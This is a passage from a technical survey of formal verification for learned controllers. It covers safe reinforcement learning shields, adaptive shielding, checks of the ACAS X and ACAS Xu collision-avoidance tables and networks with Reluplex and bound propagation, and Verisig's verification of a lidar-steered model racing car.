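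A model can also fail to match its environment from the start. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) presents a proof that a car on a highway does not collide with its neighbours. When the researchers applied the proof to monitoring and shielding, they found that the case study's written specification did not match the simulator used for learning.

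### Several candidate models

Designers often know that one of several models is right without knowing which. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) give the agent a set of models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every model in the set. After each step, it discards the models that do not fit what happened.

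Suppose a car's brakes deliver either 4 or 8 m/s², depending on the load. At 20 m/s the car needs 50 m to stop with the weaker brakes and 25 m with the stronger ones, so at first the agent has to keep 50 m free. If it brakes once and measures 8 m/s², it discards the model with the weaker brakes, and from then on 25 m is enough.

The safety theorem now requires the designer only to include the right model in the set, rather than pick it. If the brakes in the example deliver 3 m/s², a single braking manoeuvre rules out both models. The published algorithm then permits every action, because any action counts as safe under all remaining models when none remain.

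An agent can also find the right model faster by using its actions as experiments. Fulton and Platzer describe a version that, with some probability, chooses a safe action for which the remaining models predict different outcomes. They proved that this version eventually discards all the wrong models, provided that every state has such an action for each wrong model.

To build the set, they change an existing model and adapt its proof at the same time. One change adds a disturbance to the equations of motion and enlarges the safety margins accordingly. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle and requires the controller to avoid the whole circle. A third method starts without a model and derives linear equations, a controller and a proof from recorded data.

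The main test was again cruise control, this time with an unknown factor that multiplied the car's acceleration and changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes and collected much more reward than justified speculative control, which had 204 crashes. In another simulation, a car had to cross an intersection with another car and then pass a pedestrian who might step onto a crosswalk. The agent restored the full set of models at the start of each part, because what it had learned about the other car did not apply to the pedestrian. Both simulations used simplified, discrete versions of the models, and Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proofs do not cover the code that ran.

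### Finding obstacles in images

All these filters receive the positions of obstacles as numbers. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Fulton, Hunt and colleagues list this among three assumptions that fail for real autonomous machines. The other two are that the designer knows what decisions every agent in the scene may make, and that the equations of motion are accurate enough.

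The FOSSIL system plays the Atari game Road Runner, in which a bird has to avoid a car and a coyote and pick up seed. It finds the dangerous objects by template matching, which searches the screen for places that resemble a stored picture. A monitor then checks each action against the positions found. The filter needs no template for seed, because seed is not dangerous, but the agent can still learn to collect it because it learns from the whole image.

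FOSSIL has no proof that the matching finds every car, so its safety theorem applies only when the image processing succeeds. Hunt and colleagues replaced template matching with a neural network that detects objects, and explicitly assumed that every position it outputs is within a fixed distance of the true one. The proved rule requires that much extra room, as the ground robot's rule did for errors in its own position. To train the detector, they needed only one picture of each dangerous object and one background, from which a program generated many artificial scenes.

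They compared a standard learning algorithm, PPO, with and without the filter. The table gives medians over at least four runs.

| Task | Reward without filter | Reward with filter | Unsafe actions without filter | Unsafe actions with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting crosses and avoiding circles | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
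| Cleaning up messes among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

In the cleaning task, the reward conflicts with safety. Hitting an obstacle makes it disappear and scatters new messes, so an agent can earn more reward by crashing and then cleaning up. Designers could raise the reward for safe driving, but they would have to guess how much is enough. The filter avoids that guess by preventing the agent from choosing actions that lead to a crash.

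Hunt and colleagues also proved that if a learning algorithm finds the best policy without the filter, it finds the best safe policy with it. They call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. That is plausible for these images, because the objects are simple shapes that always look much the same. But the assumption about the detector is much stronger than it sounds, because it covers every object in every image and fails if the detector overlooks a single obstacle. As a next step, they suggest testing how well such detectors withstand misleading images.

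### Filters that adapt to unknown quantities

A set of candidate models works well for a choice between two kinds of brakes, but less well for a quantity that can have any value in a range. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, leave such quantities as symbols in the model and give the controller upper and lower bounds on them. They prove the controller safe for all bounds that contain the true value. While the machine runs, measurements tighten the bounds, so the filter permits more actions without a new proof.

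One of their examples is a train that has to stop before a fixed point. Suppose it travels at 20 m/s and its brakes should slow it by 1 m/s², but an unknown disturbance may reduce this by up to half. The filter then has to reserve 20²/(2 × 0.5) = 400 m for braking. Now suppose the average of 25 sensor readings indicates a loss of only 0.1 m/s², and the random error of each reading has a standard deviation of 0.1. The filter adds a margin of 4.75 × 0.1/√25, or about 0.1, to get a bound that is wrong with a probability of at most one in a million. The loss is then at most about 0.2, and the reserve shrinks to 250 m. A single reading would need a margin of 0.48, and the resulting bound of 0.58 would be worse than the 0.5 known from the beginning.

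The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. The designer sets a safety budget, the total acceptable probability of failure, and every new bound uses up part of it. When the budget is gone, the bounds stay as they are and the agent remains restricted by them. The theorem is that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is no greater than the budget, if the environment and the sensor noise fit the model.

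The agent can learn when to use the budget and which readings to average, but it must choose before seeing their values. Otherwise it could take many readings and keep only the most favourable. For the same reason, it may not reuse a reading in a later control cycle.

The method also handles quantities that vary from place to place, such as the slope of a track. The designer only needs to know how quickly the slope can change. A measurement then gives a tight bound on the slope nearby, and the bound loosens as the train moves away.

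Feng and colleagues compared an adaptive filter with one whose bounds never change and with no filter at all. Neither filter allowed a crash.

| Task | Reward, no filter | Reward, fixed filter | Reward, adaptive filter | Crashes in training, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on unfamiliar tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
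| Train on unfamiliar tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

There were no crashes, as the theorem predicts for simulators that obey the model, so the rewards are more informative. Adapting the filter recovered about half of the reward lost with the fixed filter on the hill, and most or all of it elsewhere. The bridge is the clearest case, because a filter that cannot learn the bridge's location never lets the robot cross the river. With the adaptive filter, the robot learned to drive to the bank, switch on its lamp and follow the river until it saw the bridge. The filter added at most 15 per cent to the computing time of training.

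### The policy behind the filter

A theorem about a filter holds for every policy, so it gives no information about the policy the agent has learned. In the example of the robot near the pit, the agent proposes to accelerate at cell 3 and speed 1, and the shield makes it slow down instead. Alshiekh and colleagues allow the agent to credit the reward that follows to the action it proposed, so it may learn to prefer accelerating there. This does no harm while the shield is on, but a robot running the same policy without a shield would drive into the pit.

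One remedy is to penalise the agent whenever the filter rejects an action. Alshiekh and colleagues allow this, but warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the filter has to stay on after training with or without penalties. When Fulton and colleagues tried penalties in Road Runner, the agent performed worse overall and did not learn to avoid unsafe states. This result comes from one game in a short exploratory paper, but the penalised agents also learned worse routes on the larger grid used by Alshiekh and colleagues.

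Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, suggests including a safety margin in the reward, measured as how far each decision is from the limit set by the proved rule. This would give the agent more information than a penalty for each rejection, and the agent could detect that it is getting close to the limit before the filter has to intervene. Mitsch argues that frequent intervention is undesirable and that a filter confines learning to options engineers have already verified. After training, a separate analysis would check whether the network's outputs obey the proved rule for all inputs, and the filter would remain active in the regions where they do not. Mitsch presents this as a framework with open problems and reports no experiments with it.

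## Airborne collision avoidance: from lookup table to neural network

In airborne collision avoidance, researchers have examined the policy directly, first as a table of numbers and then as a set of neural networks. A safety filter works without this examination.

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) analysed a version of ACAS X while it was in development.

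ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table. For each sampled situation, the table holds a score for every advisory, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and ACAS X issues the advisory with the best score. The designers calculated the scores from a probabilistic model of how encounters develop. They set a large penalty for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They also set a small penalty for each advisory, because pilots will not accept a system that constantly interrupts them.

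The table divides its state space into about 29 million regions, far too many to include in a hybrid program. Jeannin and colleagues therefore left the table out of the proof. They proved in which situations each advisory is safe, then checked the table's advice against those results.

### Proving which advice is safe

The model assumes that the other aircraft, the intruder, never changes its vertical speed and that neither aircraft turns. It also assumes that the pilot obeys each advisory within a fixed delay, accelerating up or down with at least a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

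Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the same height, closing at 1,000 feet per second, and one pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. From level flight, a pilot who reacts at once and only just complies reaches this speed after 3.1 seconds, 39 feet higher. After another 2.4 seconds, the aircraft is 100 feet above the intruder. The advice is therefore safe if the aircraft start more than about 6,050 feet apart, which leaves 5.55 seconds before they come within 500 feet. A pilot who climbs harder will be higher at each moment, so this calculation covers every way of following the advice.

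If the pilot takes five seconds to react and flies level until then, the required distance grows to about 11,050 feet. The model also includes the possibility that the pilot manoeuvres the wrong way during the delay. If the pilot can accelerate downwards at 0.5 g for five seconds, the distance becomes about 45,000 feet.

Jeannin and colleagues described each safe region in two ways. The first requires the aircraft to be far enough apart, horizontally or vertically, at every future moment. This version was easier to prove in KeYmaera X, but a computer cannot evaluate it quickly because it covers infinitely many moments. They therefore also derived explicit inequalities between the present distances and speeds, and proved the two versions equivalent.

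### Checking 648 billion table entries

The comparison with the table took eight days on ten computers with 48 processor cores each. Jeannin and colleagues counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advice did not meet the proved condition but some other available advice would have.

The researchers first required every advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. About 15 billion of the 196 billion states they checked were counterexamples. The designers of ACAS X regarded many of these as false alarms, since the system often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. The researchers therefore proved that in larger regions, which they call safeable, the advice is either safe or can still be corrected by a later advisory. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples among all 648 billion states, depending on how the pilot was assumed to behave.

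In one of the original counterexamples, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 200 feet per second, so one passes over the other after 20 seconds. One is climbing at 33 feet per second, and the intruder, 600 feet higher, is descending at 25. If both continue, they reach the same height after about 10 seconds, while they are still more than 1,900 feet apart horizontally, and are 560 feet apart vertically when they pass. But the table's advisory for the climbing aircraft is not to climb. If its pilot levels off at once, the aircraft rises another 68 feet, while the intruder descends to 100 feet above the first aircraft's starting height. They then pass with 32 feet between them, unless another advisory comes in time. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it.

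In a safeable counterexample, the aircraft are 1,500 feet apart and closing slowly. The intruder is 300 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. The other aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the table advises its pilot to keep descending. ACAS X can request a descent of at most 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder still catches up. Advice to climb would have prevented the near collision.

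Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. The comparison assumes exact knowledge of both aircraft and covers only the sampled states, while the real system interpolates between them. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer later modelled encounters between aircraft as games in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2022).

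### Forty-five networks for drones

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, advises turns instead of climbs. Its five advisories are "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns at 3 degrees per second. Its table is more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that it might not fit on certified aircraft computers. Developers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

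In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked an early prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and gives each advisory a score. The system then selects the advisory with the lowest score.

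A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up, and applies a function to the sum. The function here is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons in six layers. Earlier tests had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but they could have missed a fault at an untested input.

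### Two linear cases per neuron

A ReLU neuron follows one linear equation when its input is positive (active) and another when its input is negative (inactive). For any fixed set of active neurons, the whole network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can search for an input that violates the property. But 300 neurons can be active or inactive in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex extends the simplex method so that it rarely has to check a neuron's two cases separately.

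Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, two neurons and one output y:

- a = max(0, x)
- b = max(0, −x)
- y = a + b

The article says that the output always equals the input, but these equations give |x|, which equals x only if x is not negative.

Suppose the question is whether a network's output y can be between 0.5 and 1 when its input x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables, sets all the variables to zero, and then fixes violated constraints one at a time.

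| Repair | Rule that is broken afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet; everything is 0 | y must be at least 0.5. |
| Set y to 0.5 | y must equal a + b. |
| Set the output of neuron a to 0.5 | The output of a must be the ReLU of its input. |
| Set the input of a to 0.5 | The input of a must equal x. |
| Set x to 0.5 | The input of neuron b must equal −x. |
| Set the input of b to −0.5 | None, because the ReLU of −0.5 is 0, which is already the output of b. |

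The answer is yes, with x = 0.5, and Reluplex never had to ask whether a neuron was active.

To prove that something is impossible, the search must rule out every case. Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. If x is zero or more, then a = x and b = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, then a = 0 and b = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. Since y cannot exceed 1 in either case, the property holds.

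In larger networks, Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. It also keeps calculating upper and lower limits for each neuron, because a neuron whose input must be positive needs no split. After Reluplex had split about 10 per cent of the neurons, these limits often determined which case applied to each of the others.

### Why the problem is hard

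Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the case. The proof translates 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to assign true or false to each letter in a list of clauses, such as "p or q or not r", so that every clause is true.

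If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "not r" is 1 − r. A single ReLU neuron can calculate a clause with the parts q₁, q₂ and q₃:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses. Its output can reach n exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a fast verifier for networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly. However, anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it.

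Network inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and the construction has to exclude these values. The extra neurons printed in the article also accept 0.5. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero repairs the proof, because on the range from 0 to 1 this expression is zero only at 0 and 1.

### What Reluplex found

Reluplex answered each of eight simple questions about two of the networks in at most 93 seconds. The best of five general-purpose solvers answered three of the eight, with a limit of four hours per question. Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that matter for the system.

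| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit. | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score. | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict". | 42 | Holds for all | 8 hours |
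| 4. The same, if the intruder is straight ahead and flying away more slowly than the drone. | 42 | Holds for all | 3.5 hours |
| 5, 6, 9, 10. The network gives one particular advisory in a certain region, such as "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. | 1 each | All hold | 5 to 50 hours each |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn. | 1 | No answer | – |
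| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict". | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |

The developers accepted the failures of property 2, because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice. The failure of property 8 was a real disagreement with the table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Reluplex also measured robustness, meaning how far the inputs can change before the advice does. For one of five test points, it found a change of 0.05 that altered the advice and proved that no change of 0.025 or less would.

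These proofs have a small weakness. Exact arithmetic would have been too slow, so Reluplex used rounded numbers and monitored the accumulated error. Katz and colleagues say that this monitoring increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Most of today's leading verifiers calculate limits on the output directly. In the two-neuron network, if x is between −1 and 1, then a and b are each between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This over-approximation is too loose to prove that y is at most 1, because it ignores that a and b depend on the same x and can't both be large.

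Bound propagation keeps this connection by using straight lines instead of fixed limits. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which proves the property without a split.

In larger networks, the limits calculated from the lines are usually somewhat loose. If they are too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases and calculates new limits for each. It discards each case whose limits prove the property and splits the others again. This method is called branch and bound. In the small network, even the crude limits become exact after a split, because when x is between 0 and 1, b is zero and y is at most 1.

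The verifier α,β-CROWN optimises the slopes of its lines by gradient ascent, which is similar to the method used to train networks. It includes each split when it next calculates the limits. These calculations run efficiently on graphics processors.

α,β-CROWN won the latest annual competition for such programs, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Eleven teams entered 13 tools. In 2025 there had been eight teams, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The runner-up in 2026, vibecheck, was written in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

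The 2026 competition had 3,618 questions about 553 networks, including whether small changes to an image could alter its label and whether a controller or a power system obeyed a safety rule.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
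| Generating camera images of a car ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| Classifying large images (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 |

The competition still includes the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 questions and a total time limit of six hours, or just under two minutes per question. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved property 1.

Even so, Ladner and colleagues call neural-network verification an open problem. A proof about a large network may cover little of its behaviour. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that verifiers sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of ReLU neurons when they check small changes to a single input, but that these checks cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. For properties of the full input space, they put the limit at a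 few hundred neurons.

Rounding also remains a problem because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds them. A counterexample close to the limit may therefore appear on one machine but not another, so the 2026 competition specified which software checks counterexamples. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) add that verifiers analyse a translated copy of the network, which may differ from the program that runs.

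### A verified network is not a verified aircraft

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory. Property 3 covers an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet straight ahead, with the two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the drone only about 22 feet sideways in that time. If both aircraft are at the same height, no advisory can keep them 500 feet apart. All 42 networks still satisfy the property, because it only requires them to advise a turn.

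A proof that the aircraft never collide has to cover the closed loop, in which each advisory also determines which of the 45 networks gives the next one. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed this closed loop and found unsafe behaviour in the early prototype networks.

Most closed-loop tools follow the system forward for a limited time. Teuber and colleagues instead reuse an existing proof in differential dynamic logic, the language of the ground-robot proofs, to obtain a guarantee without a time limit. Their method, VerSAILLE, has three steps:

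1. Take a proof that a controller with many permitted choices is safe. The proof supplies an invariant, and ModelPlex derives the condition that each decision has to meet.
2. Ask a network verifier whether the network ever violates this condition in a state where the invariant holds.
3. If it never does, the proved controller could have made every decision the network makes, so the safety proof also covers the network.

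Prebet and colleagues explain the idea with a car that has to keep its position p above zero and chooses a new velocity v at least every T seconds. The invariant is p > 0, and each decision must satisfy p + Tv > 0. If T is half a second, a network that always chooses v = −p passes, because p − 0.5p is positive whenever p is, but one that chooses v = −3p fails, because p − 1.5p is negative. The verifier checks a single decision and the invariant extends the result to any number of them, so a network that passes can run without a monitor.

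Real safety conditions contain squares, such as the squared speed in a braking distance, but ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which bounds each curve with straight lines and passes the resulting linear questions to an existing verifier. The straight lines can produce false counterexamples, but each counterexample lies in a region where the network is linear, so another program can check the exact condition there without analysing the whole network again. Mosaic also groups questions about the same inputs, which reduced a possible 39 trillion questions to about 19,000 for the aircraft networks.

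### Safe after two advisories, unsafe after six

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks that give vertical advice, whereas the networks that Reluplex checked give horizontal advice. They used the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved. Each vertical network has 270 ReLU neurons and is used after one particular previous advisory. The analysis covered intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below the aircraft, 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near collision.

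| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 hours | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 hours | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more | Unsafe | 5.45 hours | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more | Unsafe | 5.18 hours | 34,658 |
| Four stronger forms of "climb" and "descend" | Unsafe | 3.7 to 4.9 hours each | 5,259 to 11,323 each |

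In one counterexample, the network advises a descent after the pilot has received advice to climb. Six seconds later, the aircraft have a near mid-air collision that different advice would have prevented.

The two safe results leave out the "clear of conflict" advisory, and the theorem behind them assumes that the pilot reacts immediately. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well. However, the theorem requires each advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, so some of the counterexamples may be cases that later advice could still correct, like many of those in the original comparison with the ACAS X table.

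Teuber and colleagues trained a neural network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but the same method showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

In 2025, Prebet and colleagues used the same approach on two networks trained in a simulator to drive a car on a highway. Their proof allows the car's reaction time and braking force to vary within limits and holds for a trip of any length. The researchers found numerous counterexamples for both networks and take them as a sign of problems in the simulated training environment.

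## A model racing car steered by a neural network from laser readings

The aircraft networks receive the intruder's distance, direction and speed as exact numbers, but most robots must steer by sensor measurements. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tried to verify the closed loop of a car whose network receives only laser readings, and then drove the real car with the same networks.

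The car is an F1/10, a one-tenth-scale model built for races between self-driving cars. It can reach 40 miles per hour, but the researchers held the throttle constant at a setting that gives about 2.4 m/s, so the network only steers. The track is a square of hallways with only 90-degree right turns.

### The car, the lasers and the networks

Four numbers describe the car's state: its position (x, y), its speed v and its heading θ. With δ as the steering angle, the equations of motion are:

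- x′ = v cos θ
- y′ = v sin θ
- v′ = 1.633 (2.4 − v)
- θ′ = v tan δ / 0.45

The last number is the distance between the axles in metres. The steering angle is at most 15 degrees, so the tightest curve has a radius of 1.68 m, and a right-angle turn at top speed takes at least 1.1 seconds. The usual version of this model also includes the slip angle, the difference between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. Ivanov and colleagues set the slip angle to zero because most verification tools do not support the arctangent in its formula. The slip angle can reach 7.6 degrees at full steering by that formula, but they found that leaving it out made no significant difference to the model's predictions.

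The car's laser scanner, or lidar, sends out 1,081 rays a quarter of a degree apart. For each ray it returns the distance to the first obstacle, up to a maximum of 5 m. In the model, a ray that hits a wall reads

d / cos φ,

where d is the shortest distance from the car to that wall and φ is the angle between the ray and the direction of that shortest distance. Near a turn, up to four walls are within range. The model determines which one a ray hits by comparing the ray's direction with the directions of the two corners.

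The researchers trained the networks in simulation with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor TD3. A network earned 10 points for every step without a crash and lost 100 for a crash. Outside the turns, it also lost points for steering hard, because smooth driving is easier to verify. Each network has two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons, receives 21, 41 or 61 of the laser readings, and chooses a new steering angle ten times a second.

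The specification is that the car must not come within 0.3 m of a wall for 7 seconds. The car starts somewhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of a hallway, and in 7 seconds it goes around one turn and reaches roughly the middle of the next hallway. The proof computes the reachable set forward from the starting states, so unlike the ground robot's theorem, it covers only those 7 seconds.

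### Turning a network into a hybrid system

Reluplex and similar programs work with linear pieces, but the car's equations contain sines, cosines and tangents. The program Verisig (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) instead translates the network into a hybrid system, so that a reachability tool can analyse the network together with the plant it controls.

The translation needs neurons with a smooth function, such as the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The slope of this curve at x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), so the curve's own value determines its slope. To calculate σ(x) for a given x, Verisig adds an artificial clock t and follows the quantity g = σ(tx). It starts at 0.5 when t is 0, changes at the rate

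g′ = x g (1 − g),

and equals σ(x) when t reaches 1. Each neuron thus becomes a differential equation, like the temperature in the thermostat example.

Each layer becomes a mode in which all its neurons run for one unit of artificial time. The switch to the next mode calculates the next layer's weighted sums, sets its neurons to 0.5 and restarts the clock. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs, one between 2 and 3 and the other between 1 and 2:

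1. The first switch calculates the weighted sums. The first neuron's sum is 0.3 times the first input plus 0.2 times the second plus 0.1, which lies between 0.9 and 1.4. The second neuron's sum uses 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 in the same way and lies between 0.9 and 1.5.
2. Both neurons start at 0.5. After one unit of time, the first is between 0.71 and 0.80 and the second between 0.71 and 0.82.
3. The last switch calculates the output, three times the first neuron plus five times the second. It lies between 5.69 and 6.49.

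The car's networks use tanh, a similar curve that ranges from −1 to 1. As the artificial clock runs, g starts at 0 and follows g′ = x(1 − g²). The car stands still during this time, then drives for a tenth of a second at the new steering angle, and the cycle repeats. Flow\*, an existing tool for nonlinear hybrid systems, computes an over-approximation of the combined system's reachable set.

Verisig's first tests were on smaller problems. In one, an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. Verisig proved that a network with two layers of 16 neurons succeeds with a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.40. The proof failed for starting positions from −0.60 to −0.59, and a simulation from −0.60 ended with a reward of 88. In the other test, Verisig proved that a quadrotor with six state variables stays within 0.32 m of its planned path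 if it starts no more than 5 cm from the plan in each horizontal direction. This required 16 separate proofs, which took 11 to 59 minutes each.

### Hours of computation for a few millimetres

Verisig could not treat the 20 cm range of starting positions as one set because the over-approximation grew too large. Ivanov and colleagues cut the range into slices 5 mm wide and verified each separately. If that failed, they tried 2 mm and then 1 mm, and gave up on a network when 1 mm slices took more than ten hours.

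| Training | Neurons per layer | Rays | Networks verified | Slice width | Average time per slice | Network's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 2 and 5 mm | 1.1 and 1.6 hours | 8–9% |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 2 mm | 4.5 and 4.7 hours | 17% |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 5 mm | 1.3 to 2.4 hours | 8–12% |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 5 mm | 3.8 to 6.4 hours | 19–20% |
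| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 1 of 1, except for two slices | 2 mm | 3.3 hours | 5% |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | – | – | – |
| TD3 | 64 or 128 | 61 | 0 of 2 | – | – | – |

The slowest network needed about 255 hours of computation, at 6.4 hours for each of 40 slices, although the researchers could run many slices at once on an 80-core machine. They put the limit at about 40 rays, less than 4 per cent of a full scan. That figure is slightly high, since it comes from a single network and they stopped two of its 100 slices after 24 hours without an answer.

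More rays make the problem harder because Verisig tracks a set of possible positions and headings for the car. From some of them a ray may hit the wall before a corner, while from others it passes the corner and hits the wall beyond. The distance to each wall has a different formula, so Verisig has to follow both cases. Two ambiguous rays can give four cases and ten can give 1,024, and new cases can arise at every scan. With 21 rays, the number of cases per slice averaged between 1.3 and 3.0, which was still manageable. In a full scan, with rays a quarter of a degree apart, an uncertainty of two degrees in the heading would make about eight rays ambiguous at each corner.

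Uncertainty about the car's heading also makes the laser readings uncertain. Suppose a wall is 1 m to the car's right. A ray pointing straight at it measures 1 m, and turning the car by one degree changes this by less than a millimetre. A ray at 75 degrees to that direction measures 3.86 m, and one more degree makes it 4.13 m. A small range of headings therefore produces a large range of inputs to the network, which produces a range of steering angles and then an even larger range of positions.

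This explains why the network accounts for only about a tenth of the verification time with 64 neurons per layer and a fifth with 128. Most of the time goes to the car's motion and the laser model, so a faster network verifier would save little. A network's size also affects verification less than its sensitivity to its inputs does. In simulation, the networks that needed narrow slices, or that Verisig could not verify, steered the car along widely different paths from nearby starting points.

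### The same networks in a real hallway

The researchers then tested the twelve 21-ray networks on the real car, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the one in the model. Each network drove ten times for seven seconds with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with the hallway unchanged. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Networks | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, unchanged hallway |
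|---|---|---|
| 7 verified with 5 mm slices | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| 3 verified with 2 mm slices | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| 2 not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| All 12 | 109 of 120 | 72 of 120 |

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the article, gives 76 safe runs in the unchanged hallway because it lists nine safe runs instead of five for one network. In both versions, one verified network drove safely in none of its ten runs there, and another in two of ten.

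These crashes are consistent with the proof, which relies on a laser model that assumes no ray is lost to reflection. In reality, a ray that strikes a shiny surface at an angle can bounce away without returning. The network then receives a reading of 5 m, as if there were an opening, where the wall may be less than a metre away. The model is fairly accurate for other rays. When Ivanov and colleagues compared it with real scans taken with the car standing still, more than 90 per cent of the rays that were not reflected away came within 5 cm of the predicted distance. They suspect that the larger errors came mostly from measuring the car's orientation.

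To check this explanation, they removed five laser rays at random near the turn in simulation. Four networks then completed 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of their runs safely. On the real car, the same four had completed 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs safely. The rates match only roughly, but the order is the same, which suggests that missing rays are enough to cause the crashes.

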